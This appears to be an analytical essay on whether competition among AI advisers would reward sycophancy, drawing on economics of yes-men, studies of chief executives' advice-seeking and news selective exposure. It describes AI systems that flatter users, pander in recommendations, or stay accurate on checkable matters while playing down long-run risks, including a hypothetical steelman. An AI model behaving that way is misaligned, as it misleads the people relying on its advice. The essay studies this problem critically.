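# Would competition among AI advisers reward telling people what they want to hear?

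## What has to be shown, and the terms needed

An AI adviser is any AI system that a person or an institution consults before a decision, such as a chatbot that a couple asks about a mortgage or a forecasting tool that a health ministry asks about next winter's flu. The *principal* is the person or institution that receives the advice and makes the decision. Companies sell most AI advisers, and a principal who dislikes one can switch to another. As with courtiers and consultants, principals may drop the adviser that brings bad news and keep the one that agrees with them. If enough of them do, candid advisers will go out of business. Warnings about the distant future seem especially likely to drive principals away, because they are unwelcome now and nobody can confirm them for years.

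### The hope, and the objection to it

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, made the hopeful case in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. His example is COVID-19, which did more than $10 trillion in damage. Public health experts knew that another pandemic would come, and Shulman estimates that governments could have justified spending $100 billion a year on prevention, but they did nothing on that scale. He suggests that an AI adviser with a credible record could have told politicians "you're going to regret it" and shown them how the outbreak would hurt their chances of re-election.

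Shulman's argument relies on politicians' fear of blame rather than on their becoming wiser. A local official who hides an outbreak does so for fear of blame, and following the AI's advice would protect that official from it. A minister could cite the same advice to justify buying vaccines that might turn out to be useless. A leader who overruled a forecast that every voter knew about would look much worse if the forecast came true.

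Other writers rest larger hopes on the same mechanism. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state by degrees, without any AI system setting out to seize power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper of that name, replies that a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies. If developers can make AI systems serve their users faithfully, those people could have truthful assistants to warn them if they were heading for catastrophe, and presumably they would want them. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), a personal essay from a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, gives a rough idea of how much it matters whether such warnings get through. Its author thinks that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors"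 by powerful people who do not want one and underestimate the danger. The author guesses that the probability of a takeover would more than halve if people held well-calibrated beliefs about that danger.

The same optimists also state the objection best. Shulman says that almost nobody wants a service that openly promises to lie to them; even the Soviet party newspaper was called *Pravda*, "truth". Yet people seem to prefer news that affirms their side, and a seller could cater to that under a pretext, which he calls a fig leaf. A customer might hold that some religious or political commitment is beyond question, notice that the supposedly honest AI tends to weaken it, and ask for an assistant that helps keep it strong. The resulting product would reason normally about code and plumbing but strangely about the protected subject. Shulman's best guess is still that AI will hugely favour the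 truth.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* includes a "steelman", the strongest version its author can give of a view they doubt. In it, hundreds of companies adapt and market AI products. People come to say that they don't care what happens twenty years from now, and most use systems that play down long-run risks. A minority still buys truthful systems, but everyone else denies that these are more truthful and takes the minority's warnings as an attack on their own status. Sellers spend less on truthfulness as customers stop asking for it. The popular systems stay accurate wherever customers can check them, which makes the story more plausible, since a product that was wrong about everything would soon lose its buyers. The author offers no data for this story, and the hope that competition would reward truthfulness has no data behind it either.

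### Five claims that can each fail

The objection packs together five claims:

1. Principals prefer agreeable advice to candid advice.
2. The preference shows in what they use or buy.
3. Developers detect the preference and respond to it.
4. Competition between developers strengthens the response.
5. Long delays remove the correction that bad outcomes would otherwise bring.

Any of these could be false, including the claim that people prefer welcome answers. Someone about to pay for a bridge has a strong reason to want to be told if it will fall down, and Forethought observes that people often choose the truth when the choice is clear enough to them. Timing may matter as much as temperament, since people may back a truth-seeking method while they expect it to support what they already believe, then turn against it once they learn that it won't. If so, a ministry that commits to a forecaster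 for five years before seeing any forecasts could end up with a more candid adviser than a ministry that can cancel after each report.

What people say they like is also weak evidence of what they will pay for. A user may give a flattering answer five stars but take an important question to a blunter system. In a company or government department, the people who choose the software are often not the people whose plans it will criticise, and they may base their choice on accuracy tests.

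Developers have to notice the preference before they can serve it. They can learn of it from *preference data*, the records of which of several AI answers people rated higher, which they use to train and select models. They can also notice it and decline to act on it, out of principle or fear of scandal. The *default model*, an AI system behaving as its developer ships it, with no added instruction to agree or to challenge, matters most because a principal who orders a system to attack a plan has already asked for criticism. *Market selection*, the growth of some products and decline of others through customers' choices, works whether or not any developer intends the result. Fortune (2026) reported that all 11 leading systems in a study in *Science* were sycophantic to some degree. We would expect that result if the objection were right, but a training defect that no customer ever wanted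 could also produce it.

Competition might even make advice more accurate, because a rival can win customers by showing that the market leader gave bad advice. In economists' models, competition makes advice more or less accurate depending on the assumptions about customers.

The claim about delay needs two more terms. *Outcome feedback* is later evidence that shows the customer whether the advice was right, and the *horizon* is the time between the advice and the outcome it concerns. A tip about next week's weather has a horizon of days, while advice on where to build a sea wall has a horizon of decades. Forethought draws a related contrast between building technology, where tests usually show quickly whether a thing works, and understanding or forecasting the world, where feedback is poorer. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, on how automated research will change tools for finding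 out what is true, expects that building such tools will eventually be easier than making sure that people trust the right ones and that the tools track the truth where nobody can easily verify it. A principal facing a long horizon can still check an adviser's short-range forecasts, since an adviser that forecasts the next thirty years can also forecast the next six months. But a good short-range record may not show that the adviser is candid about the long range, because the steelman's selectively honest systems would also pass that check.

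The full objection needs all five claims to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. They are probably not independent (a very strong preference would also be easier for developers to detect), which would raise the figure, but claims that are each plausible can still be unlikely to all be true.

Weaker versions of the claim can hold even if one step fails. If competition made no difference, a single dominant company could still sell an adviser that flatters. Or agreeable advisers could take most of the market without driving out the candid ones, so any principal who looked for a candid adviser could still find one. That may be all the hope requires. Shulman's argument depends on the people who already hold power, who can have their own AI systems built or audited by people they trust and do not have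 to persuade everyone else to listen. The steelman deliberately sets aside the case of a small elite, because its author finds it hard to see how such people would be disempowered. Market share is therefore an imperfect measure of what matters, since one head of government with a candid adviser may count for more than a million users with agreeable ones.

### Content and tone

*Agreeable advice* is advice whose content leans towards what the principal already believes or wants, whatever its tone. *Candid advice* reports the adviser's best judgement even when it is unwelcome. When a plan is good and its owner hopes to hear so, a candid adviser and a flatterer will both say it is good. Their advice differs only when the adviser's best judgement is bad news, so we can't tell which kind of advice an adviser gives by counting how often it agrees with people.

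An adviser's tone can vary separately from whether it agrees with the customer. "I can see why you love this house, and the survey suggests that the foundations are failing" is warm and candid. "Fine. Buy it" is curt and agreeable. Customers who prefer the warm sentence may just like good manners, which a developer could provide without making the advice less accurate. Evidence that people enjoy warmth therefore does not show that they prefer agreeable advice.

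*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the evidence supports. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly, as excessive or uncritical validation, and sorts it by what the system validates: a claim of fact (informational sycophancy), an evaluation (cognitive) or a feeling (affective). Affective sycophancy is the closest of the three to tone, but it can also convey content. For example, telling a man that he is right to be furious with his sister means accepting his account of what she did.

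Sycophancy also differs from hallucination, in which a system makes claims with no basis in reality or in its data. Du and colleagues point out that a sycophantic answer may be accurate in every detail and still please by what it stresses and what it leaves out. They also distinguish machine flattery from human flattery. A courtier flatters on purpose, to get something, and usually in front of colleagues who may mock it. An AI system's flattery emerges from training data, optimisation targets and design choices, and it normally takes place in private.

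### Why a principal without vanity may still mark down bad news

People may prefer an adviser who agrees with them for two different reasons. A *taste for agreement* means valuing agreement because it is pleasant, whether or not it is accurate. An *inference from agreement* means judging an adviser more competent because its advice matches one's prior belief. This inference involves no vanity. For example, someone who is sure that Paris is the capital of France will reasonably think less of a guide who says it is Lyon.

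A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. A principal is 80% sure that a plan is sound and consults a new adviser. The adviser is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or mediocre, meaning right 60% of the time. It answers "sound" or "unsound", and each type of adviser is as accurate when the plan is sound as when it is unsound.

A good adviser says "sound" when the plan is sound and the adviser is right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or when the plan is unsound and the adviser is wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), which makes 0.74 in all. For a mediocre adviser the same sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that an adviser who said "sound" is the good one:

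0.5 × 0.74 / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.56) ≈ 0.57

"Unsound" comes from a good adviser with probability 0.26 and from a mediocre one with probability 0.44, so after bad news the chance falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.44), or about 37%. Agreement has raised the adviser's standing by seven points and disagreement has lowered it by thirteen, before anyone knows whether the plan was any good. The penalty grows with the principal's confidence:

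| Principal's prior confidence that the plan is sound | Chance that the adviser is the good one, after "sound" | After "unsound" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 57% | 37% |
| 95% | 59% | 25% |

The warning lowers the confidence of the principal in the middle row from 80% to about 57%, which might be enough to stop the plan. But the principal now also has a reason to consult someone else next time.

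The inference is valid so far because the advisers in the example answer honestly. That honesty is at risk when an adviser's survival depends on its standing. An adviser that always said "sound" to this principal would always score 57%, and if every adviser did so, the verdicts would be worthless. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) bases a model of news on this inference. In the model, to build a reputation for quality, firms slant their reports towards what customers already believe, and the slant can leave all customers and firms worse off. The model also predicts less slant when customers get independent evidence of the truth.

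The invented case shows why. Suppose the plan goes ahead and fails. An adviser who had warned against it now has a 60% chance of being the good one (0.9 against 0.6), and an adviser who had approved it has a 20% chance (0.1 against 0.4). These figures no longer depend on the principal's original opinion. If the horizon is a month, the candid adviser recovers its standing after a month, but if it is thirty years, the principal will have switched advisers long before then.

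Taste and inference call for different remedies. If a principal favors agreement only because they infer accuracy from it, proof of an adviser's accuracy should correct that preference. A principal with a taste for agreement could read the same proof and still prefer the flatterer.

A customer may also stay with an adviser because they know how to correct for the adviser's slant, whether or not the two agree. *The Price of a Familiar Perspective* (Lukyanov and Pototskiy, 2026) describes an investor who has followed one analyst for years and knows how much optimism to subtract from her reports. A new analyst may be just as expert but less useful, because the investor doesn't yet know her slant. In the paper's model, a known slant doesn't make a report less valuable, however large it is; only uncertainty about the slant does. Suppose that the adviser's own evidence is exactly as informative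 as what the customer already knew, and that the customer is as unsure of the adviser's slant as of the matter in question. The paper's formula then implies that a report from a new adviser removes a third of the customer's expected squared error. A report that follows four earlier ones from the same adviser removes about 43%, and a report from an adviser whose slant is fully known removes half.

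Customers may therefore stay with a like-minded adviser only because they have had practice interpreting its reports. Outcome feedback helps customers interpret whatever past reports they can see. Lukyanov and Pototskiy find that if customers can see only their usual source's reports, better feedback increases that source's advantage over an equally expert rival. Once customers can also see some of the rival's past reports, better feedback can reduce that advantage instead.

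## Testing whether leaders choose advisers who agree with them

Stories about leaders ruined by yes-men are easy to find. CBS News' *The evils of yes-men and groupthink* describes a merger of two technology companies that its author took part in and that ended in $2 billion of losses. Executives at one company made their technology sound better than it was, and the chief executive of the other believed them. The author blames that chief executive's ego, which the sellers willingly flattered.

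Such a story could have at least three causes. The chief executive may have picked advisers who would agree with him. His advisers may have had doubts and kept them quiet. Or everyone may have believed in the deal because they had similar careers and read the same reports. Only the first would show the preference for agreement that the objection depends on. Advisers may keep quiet because of how the company pays them, and people who think alike will agree even if nobody wants them to.

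Anecdotes can't separate these causes, and most come from disasters, because people rarely write about a chief executive who heard only agreement and turned out to be right. Better evidence would come from changing one possible cause at a time and checking whether the agreement persists.

| Change | If the leader selects agreeable advisers | If advisers hide what they know | If both sides think alike |
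|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the advisers for their opinions anonymously | They still agree | They disagree more | They still agree |
| Let someone else pick advisers from the same profession | Agreement falls | Agreement continues | Agreement continues |
| Take the advisers' pay and promotion out of the leader's hands | Agreement continues, at least at first | Agreement falls | Agreement continues |

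Selection and self-censorship can both occur in the same case. A leader who sacks a critic is selecting advisers, but colleagues who saw it happen may also start to hide their own doubts.

### How a boss who wants the truth ends up with a yes-man

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains how advisers can come to hide what they know even though the boss would rather they didn't. In the model, which the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* describes, a boss needs to estimate a number, such as how many units a new product will sell. She has a rough estimate and employs an analyst to make a better one. She can't see how hard he works, and in the basic version nobody ever learns the true number, so she can judge his report only by comparing it with her own estimate. Paying him more the closer his report is to her estimate rewards effort up to a point, because careful research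 brings his estimate nearer to the truth and therefore, on average, nearer to hers.

Once the analyst can find out what she thinks, he earns the most by reporting his best guess of her estimate instead of his best guess of sales.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the size of the gap. The analyst's research points to sales of 100,000 units, and he has picked up a hint that the boss expects 200,000. Let *s* be the variance (the expected squared error) of his research, *b* the variance of the boss's estimate, and *h* the variance of the hint as a guide to what she thinks. If the errors are independent and nobody has any other information, the weight he should put on the hint is:

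- *s* / (*s* + *b* + *h*) if he is estimating sales
- (*s* + *b*) / (*s* + *b* + *h*) if he is estimating the boss's opinion

With all three variances equal, the weights are one third and two thirds. An honest analyst would report about 133,000, since the boss may know something he doesn't. An analyst who cares only about his pay would report about 167,000. If this second analyst knew the boss's opinion exactly, *h* would be zero and he would report 200,000, so she would learn nothing from his report. Without any hint of her opinion, both kinds of analyst would report 100,000.

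The boss wanted the research so that she could combine it with her own view. But the analyst's report partly repeats her view, and she may mistake that for independent confirmation. She can't fully correct for this because she doesn't know exactly what the analyst has heard about her view.

Stronger incentives make this worse. Suppose the analyst cares as much about staying close to his honest estimate as about matching the boss's. He will split the difference and report 150,000. If she triples the reward for closeness, he will report about 158,000. A bigger reward also gives him more reason to spend time finding out what she thinks rather than studying the market. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest, although it then loses the effort the incentives were meant to encourage. The model also predicts that firms will centralise more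 decisions than they would if employees did not conform.

The argument depends on the boss being unable to check the answer. If the analyst forecasts sales and the figures arrive within a year, she can pay him according to how close he came. She can't do that with a forecast for 2050 unless she defers his pay until then.

In this model, a boss should hide her opinion until the report is in. Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses with yes-men instead make their opinions clear and encourage subordinates to talk to one another. The post suggests that these bosses may be displaying dominance, or may have bosses of their own who will think less of a manager whose staff disagree with her. If so, the boss wants the agreement for show, and the conformity is not just a side effect of paying for effort.

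Subordinates can also benefit from disagreeing with their boss. Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that people sometimes defy an instruction to look talented. When only the subordinate knows how good his information is, contradicting the boss suggests that he is confident in it. A reader of the Overcoming Bias post reported something similar from workplaces where it was more fashionable to disagree with management, perhaps because "a geek always wants to look smarter than a suit". This is one person's impression, but it fits the theory, which implies that a workplace where people often disagree with the boss may be no more honest than one where they usually agree.

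Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that companies which rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government, where no market punishes the practice. This seems to overstate how reliably markets correct the problem, since a company can lose money for years before it fails, and its rivals may have yes-men too. But Block has a point that outside checks on results matter, and a ministry often faces weaker ones than a manufacturer does.

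### Why an insecure ruler may want a weaker adviser

Prendergast's boss would prefer a frank and competent analyst if she could get one. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin describe a ruler who may prefer a less competent adviser. His vizier, or chief minister, can betray him by joining a plot. A competent vizier is better at judging whether a plot will succeed, which makes him more useful to the ruler but also more dangerous, because he knows when he would gain from betrayal. A less competent vizier can't tell, so he has less reason to risk it. A secure ruler can accept the danger of a competent vizier, but a ruler with many enemies may choose a less competent one who is more likely to stay loyal.

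In later work, Egorov and Sonin add repression to their model. Repression makes the ruler less likely to lose power but raises the stakes if he does, so he puts still more weight on loyalty. Bad decisions and repression then reinforce each other. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, derives a similar preference for loyalty from subordinates' prospects outside the regime. If the dictator falls, mediocre officials have more to lose than capable ones, who may do well under the next regime.

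*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by a co-author of the vizier paper, calls the paper's model a "toy model", meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. The model shows why a clever ruler might choose a poor adviser, but not how many rulers do. Loyalty also differs from agreement, since a loyal but mediocre adviser might tell the ruler frankly that a plan is bad if the adviser could see that it was. The ruler in the model misses warnings because he has hired someone who can't produce them, and he could do that even if he didn't mind bad news.

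A milder version of this happens in companies. *Protecting Your Friends*, by Hadlock, Huang and colleagues, found that division managers with connections to the chief executive were much less likely to leave the firm and much more likely to be promoted. Connected managers' departures were unrelated to how well their divisions performed, and these managers were relatively poor at rescuing a division in deep trouble. Their jobs also seemed safer in firms with weaker governance. This is good evidence that leaders keep people for reasons other than competence, but it doesn't show that connected managers agreed with their chief executives more than other managers did.

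### Whom chief executives consult when business is bad

The best evidence about whom leaders choose to ask for advice comes from a survey reported in *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends* (McDonald and Westphal, 2003). In January 1999, McDonald and Westphal sent a questionnaire to the chief executives of 600 large companies, and 241 of the replies came with enough company data to analyse. They asked each chief executive which senior managers at other firms they had gone to for advice on strategy in the past year, and how often. They then compared the answers with each firm's market-to-book ratio (its stock market value divided by its accounting value), adjusted for industry.

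On average, chief executives sought such advice about nine times a year. Friends supplied 74% of it and people in the same industry 75%, so chief executives mostly consulted people like themselves. Those at poorly performing firms did not seek more advice overall from other firms, but they took more of it from friends and less from everyone else.

The paper reports regression coefficients, which are hard to picture. On the standard reading of that kind of model, a firm one standard deviation below average on market-to-book would have a chief executive who consulted:

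- friends about 11% more often, and non-friends about 10% less often
- people in the same industry about 31% more often, and people outside it about 19% less often
- people with a similar professional background about 7% more often, with no clear change for people with a different one

For an average chief executive, 11% more advice from friends means less than one extra conversation a year. The shift towards advisers in the same industry is larger, at about two conversations a year. These differences are real, but far too small to suggest that leaders in trouble shut out every stranger.

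Small shifts in whom chief executives consult may still matter. Firms whose chief executives took more advice from friends later changed their mix of products and countries less, especially after poor performance. Heavier reliance on friends and similar executives was generally followed by worse performance three or four years later. McDonald and Westphal also tried to rule out the reverse explanation, that bad advice had caused the initial poor performance. They controlled for whom each chief executive had consulted earlier, and found the same pattern for five of their six measures in a later survey of 123 chief executives.

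The survey did not record the advice itself, so a friend who recommended selling a division counts the same as one who recommended waiting for it to recover. McDonald and Westphal infer from other research that friends and people in the same trade tend to confirm a chief executive's beliefs. If so, these leaders selected advisers who honestly think as they do, and no adviser had to hide a different opinion. The choice also need not come from vanity. McDonald and Westphal's theory is partly that people who have become unsure of their beliefs see members of their own group as more expert, which is closer to treating agreement as a sign of expertise than to simply liking it.

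Later research broadly supports the pattern. Shenghui Ma, Yasemin Kor and David Seidl reviewed 65 studies of how chief executives seek advice, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Confirming behaviour* (2020) summarises the results. Chief executives of struggling companies prefer internal advisers, who are more likely to confirm what they already think. When they seek outside advice, they tend to choose friendly contacts or people with similar backgrounds. The summary gives no effect sizes, and the review probably includes McDonald and Westphal's study, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. According to the summary, chief executives are also especially likely to seek advice when business is bad, whereas McDonald and Westphal found no general increase. These findings may be compatible, because McDonald and Westphal counted only advice from other firms.

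### What their colleagues tell them

*Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) came closer to measuring what chief executives hear. It studied 451 chief executives of American companies with more than $100 million in sales, and asked 3,135 of the managers and directors who dealt with them to report their own flattery. On average, these colleagues said they had complimented the chief executive in a way that slightly exaggerated his or her insight 3.64 times in twelve months. They also said they had expressed agreement on a strategic issue without fully sharing the opinion, on average 3.31 times.

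One manager in the preliminary interviews described praising a chief executive for leading his company well through a difficult period. The manager did not mention that industry conditions had also been improving and might have been the main reason for the recovery.

Chief executives with higher social status, measured by things like board seats and elite education, received more flattery (a correlation of 0.31). Those who were flattered more overrated themselves more, compared with how their colleagues rated them (0.24), and changed their firms' strategy less over the next two years (−0.29). Squaring that last figure suggests that differences in flattery are associated with about 8% of the variation in strategic change, which is modest but not trivial for one social habit. In the researchers' fuller model, overconfidence reduced strategic change when performance was poor, which is when change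 was most likely to help. Flattery was also associated with continued poor performance and, eventually, with the chief executive's dismissal.

Three checks by Park and colleagues help to separate the causes. To test for selection, they looked at whether high-status chief executives surrounded themselves with low-status people, who flatter the most. They found that these chief executives did not seek out low-status people more often or appoint more of them as directors. To test for concealment, they counted how often colleagues passed on negative information about matters such as performance, competitors or the execution of the strategy. Chief executives who received more flattery did not receive less of this bad news. Honest like-mindedness can't explain the flattery, because the questions were specifically about praise and agreement that went beyond what the colleague believed.

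So the colleagues seem to have concealed their opinions rather than the facts. A chief executive could learn that profits were down and still hear repeatedly that the strategy was brilliant. This failure is subtler than withholding bad news, and counting the bad news that reaches a leader would miss it.

The check on selection is the weakest of the three, because a chief executive could choose agreeable people of any status and comparing status would not reveal it. The study also relies on people admitting to flattery, although the chief executives' own counts closely matched their colleagues'. It is also correlational, so some other trait might make a chief executive both pleasant to flatter and slow to change. The results did hold up when the researchers controlled for narcissism and, in a smaller sample of 313, for earlier overconfidence. James Westphal worked on both this survey and the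 one about friends, so more studies by other teams would help.

Psychologists have studied how people give and receive bad news outside the boardroom. Rosen and Tesser (1970) examined the withholding of bad news, and John, Blunden and Liu (2019) examined dislike of the person who brings it. Such dislike gives a leader a motive to replace advisers who bring bad news, and gives those advisers a motive to keep quiet. But a leader may dislike an adviser without replacing them.

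### Hearing advice and ignoring it

A leader may also hear candid advice and give it too little weight. *The Decision-Making Flaw in Powerful People*, a strategy+business article, summarises four studies of power and advice by Kelly See and three colleagues, but gives no effect sizes. In the first study, 208 professionals rated their own power at work, and their co-workers rated how willing they were to take advice. Those who felt more powerful got lower ratings from their co-workers and were more confident in their own judgement.

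The other three studies used estimation tasks. In one, 63 students guessed the tuition fees of seven universities and then saw another student's guesses, which were actually the correct figures. Students who felt more powerful adjusted their own guesses less towards those figures. In another, more than 250 adults estimated the value of coins in three jars. The researchers asked some to recall a time when they held great influence, others to recall a time when they held very little, and a control group to list their recent meals. Those who recalled having great influence gave less weight to a correct estimate from a peer.

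In the last study, 126 business students did a similar exercise with advice of varying accuracy. High-power participants ended up less accurate than low-power ones, who improved their guesses by averaging them with the adviser's.

These experiments support a causal claim better than the surveys do, because the researchers assigned people to remember feeling powerful or powerless. But remembering a powerful moment for a few minutes only weakly resembles running a company. The participants also didn't choose their advisers and had no obvious reason to want one tuition figure over another. They discounted advice because they were confident, not because it was unwelcome. The researchers therefore suggest that organisations collect advice before a leader has formed an opinion, and discourage leaders from committing themselves in public too early.

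### Leaders who look for disagreement

Some leaders do consult people who see things differently. In the review Kor co-authored, chief executives relied more on outside contacts when their companies pursued innovation or tried to stand out from rivals, because outsiders bring more varied experience. They preferred insiders when the aim was efficiency in a stable market. Both choices could be sensible responses to the company's needs.

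*Getting Them To Think Outside The Circle* (McDonald, Khanna and Westphal, 2008) found that corporate governance affects whom chief executives consult outside the firm, and that consulting people with different perspectives improves performance. If a company's rules for its chief executive can change whom the executive consults, a preference for agreement can't fully explain the choice of advisers.

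The details of those rules matter, though. Separating the jobs of chief executive and board chair is a standard way to make a board more independent, but in the 2003 data, chief executives at companies that had done this consulted friends more. The difference was about 39%, reading the coefficients as before. Perhaps chief executives who feel watched go to friends for support. An independent board did not by itself get leaders to consult people who would disagree with them.

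Overall, the research supports a fairly weak version of the claim that leaders choose advisers who agree with them. Leaders have a moderate preference for people like themselves, which is stronger in bad years, but some prefer people who are different. There is better evidence that colleagues exaggerate their agreement with leaders than that leaders choose them for agreeing.

### Which causes would carry over to an AI adviser

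Prendergast's problem can affect an AI adviser even though it has no career to protect. The mechanism requires a score that depends on an evaluator who can't check the truth, and some clue to what the evaluator thinks. Developers provide the score when they train a system on users' ratings. Users provide the clue when they include their own opinion in a question, whereas Prendergast's boss could keep her opinion to herself. The mechanism doesn't require an intention to deceive, which fits Du and colleagues' point that an AI system's flattery emerges from its training.

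In the study by Park and colleagues, people flattered chief executives for a more personal reason, hoping for favours such as board seats. An AI system has no use for such favours. Ithai Stern, who co-wrote the study, urged chief executives to get advice "from people who do not depend on you", CBS News reported. An AI adviser fits that description in one way, because it has no livelihood to lose if it offends the chief executive. But the company that sells it does depend on him, as one customer among many.

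Choosing advisers who agree could be easier with AI than with people. Dismissing a trusted colleague is expensive and unpleasant, and may end a friendship, while cancelling a subscription takes a minute. But the selection that McDonald and Westphal observed depended on friendship, industry and shared training, and a chief executive has none of those ties to software. We therefore can't infer from their results whether the same person would choose a chatbot because it agreed with him. The experiments on power have a similar limitation, because the advice in them came from other people. A confident leader might discount a machine's advice even more, or might accept it more readily than a rival's.

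An AI adviser can also be like-minded, even though it hasn't spent thirty years in the same industry as the person asking. If a company gives it the existing strategy papers and asks for comments, it will start from many of the company's assumptions, and its agreement will look more independent than it is.

Whether a ruler has reason to fear a capable AI adviser depends on who controls it. He may well fear the foreign company that runs a chatbot, or the officials who can read his questions, even though he need not fear that the chatbot itself will seize power. An insecure ruler might therefore choose a weaker system that he controls over a better one that he doesn't. He would then get worse advice because he was worried about security, even if he were willing to hear bad news.

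*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) may fit AI advisers better than the models based on career concerns. It describes an adviser who shares the principal's preferences, except that it gives no weight to the value of doing nothing. For example, a family might be choosing between two houses and staying where they are. The adviser knows that the older house would suit them better, but the newer one looks better on paper. If the adviser recommended the older house, the family might not believe it and might buy neither. The adviser therefore recommends the newer house, even when both adviser and family would be better off with the older one. A developer that judged its system by how often customers followed its recommendations would push it in the same direction, even if no customer had asked for flattery.

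## Testing whether news audiences choose agreement over accuracy

A chief executive who consults a friend may want agreement, or may trust the friend. The preference for agreement is easier to isolate in news, because readers can switch outlets easily, most have never met the editor, and researchers can check an article against the document it reports on. Newspaper readers, unlike people seeking advice, seldom have to act on what they read, but there are decades of evidence on whether people choose news that agrees with them.

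### Three ways to measure the preference

Researchers can offer people a set of articles in a laboratory and record which ones they pick. Because the researchers control the set, they can make the articles differ only in viewpoint. But this method can exaggerate people's preference for articles they agree with, since real articles rarely have their viewpoints labeled so clearly. It can also hide that preference if people who know they are being watched pick the opposing article to look open-minded.

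Records of what people read avoid both problems but create others. Someone may read a conservative paper because it is the local paper or because colleagues pass it around. The psychologists Freedman and Sears called this "de facto selectivity". According to *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation*, they argued that education, occupation and social ties expose people to agreeable information they didn't look for. The opposite error can also occur: a liberal who visits a conservative site for the football results will look like a reader with broad political tastes. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, argue that some viewers are drawn to partisan channels by their non-political attractions and get into the habit of watching a slant they don't fully share.

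A third approach is to look at what people give up to get a source, whether money, time or space in their inbox. This screens out idle choices but doesn't show why people chose the source. A subscriber may pay for a like-minded paper because they believe it is more accurate.

Likes and shares are easier to collect than any of these, but they make people look more partisan than they are. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, built a copy of a social media site and gave people two minutes to scroll through equal numbers of political posts from each part of the political spectrum. The site cut off every post after about 100 characters, so people had to click "Read more" to see the rest. In one British and three American studies, people's politics predicted what they liked and shared much better than what they opened to read.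 A company that learned its customers' tastes from their approval would overestimate how much they want to avoid the other side.

### A moderate preference that usefulness can reverse

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies with nearly 8,000 participants. Most were experiments in which people chose between information that supported their attitudes, beliefs or behaviour and information that challenged them. On average, people preferred the supportive information by 0.36 standard deviations, which by the usual conversion means odds of almost two to one in its favour.

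The preference was weaker when the belief had little to do with people's values, when they were not strongly committed to it, when they were not closed-minded, when somebody had just supported their view, and when the information on offer was poor. Feeling confident that they were right also weakened the preference, even though caring about the belief made the preference stronger.

The finding about confidence helps separate the two motives for preferring agreement. If people avoided opposing articles only because they inferred that the writers were incompetent, the most confident people should have avoided them most, as in the example of the principal and the unknown adviser. Hart and colleagues found that less confident people avoided them more, which suggests that many people wanted reassurance.

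People's preference for information that agreed with them reversed when opposing information would help them achieve a goal. For example, someone preparing for a debate needs the other side's best arguments.

### What readers' politics do to newspapers

A preference measured in a laboratory might be too weak to affect what companies sell. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, tested whether such a preference affects American daily newspapers. They first measured slant by comparing each newspaper's wording with that of members of Congress, so that the measure did not depend on anyone's opinion of the coverage. In the debate over Social Security, for example, Republicans spoke of "personal accounts" and Democrats of "private accounts". The more a newspaper favored Republican phrases over Democratic ones, the more right-leaning it scored.

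Gentzkow and Shapiro then compared each newspaper's slant with the politics of the places it served. They measured local politics by campaign contributions in each zip code, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is “media bias” just good business?* (2006), a blog post on an early version of the study. They also estimated how demand for a newspaper depended on its slant, worked out which slant would earn each newspaper the most, and compared that with its actual slant.

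Readers had an economically significant preference for like-minded news, and newspapers responded strongly to it. Readers' preferences accounted for about 20% of the variation in measured slant, and the owner's identity accounted for far less. A summary of the working paper reports no significant correlation between owners' ideology and their newspapers' slant. So if a newspaper in a conservative town sounds conservative, its readers are a more likely cause than its owner.

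Twenty per cent is a lot for one cause, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The measure also captures vocabulary, not accuracy. A newspaper can write "personal accounts" throughout and get every figure right, so its conservative readers may be enjoying familiar wording without losing any information. Some of this slant may be closer to an AI adviser's tone than to the content of its advice.

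### What people read when nobody gives them a menu

If readers overwhelmingly preferred news they agreed with, liberals and conservatives would read entirely different news. In *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011), Gentzkow and Shapiro tested this by calculating the conservative share of the audience at the sites the average conservative visited, then at the sites the average liberal visited. The shares were about 61% and 53%. The difference, which they call the isolation index, was 7.5 percentage points. It would have been 100 if the two groups had never shared a site.

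*(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (Guess, 2021) used Americans' browsing records from 2015 and 2016 and also found that most people had fairly moderate news diets. *Polarization of news diets over time* (Kmetty, Stefkovics and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Guess's results as a 65% overlap between the diets of Democrats and Republicans in 2015 and a 50% overlap during the 2016 presidential election. It also cites an estimate that only about 4% of Americans have an isolated partisan news diet online.

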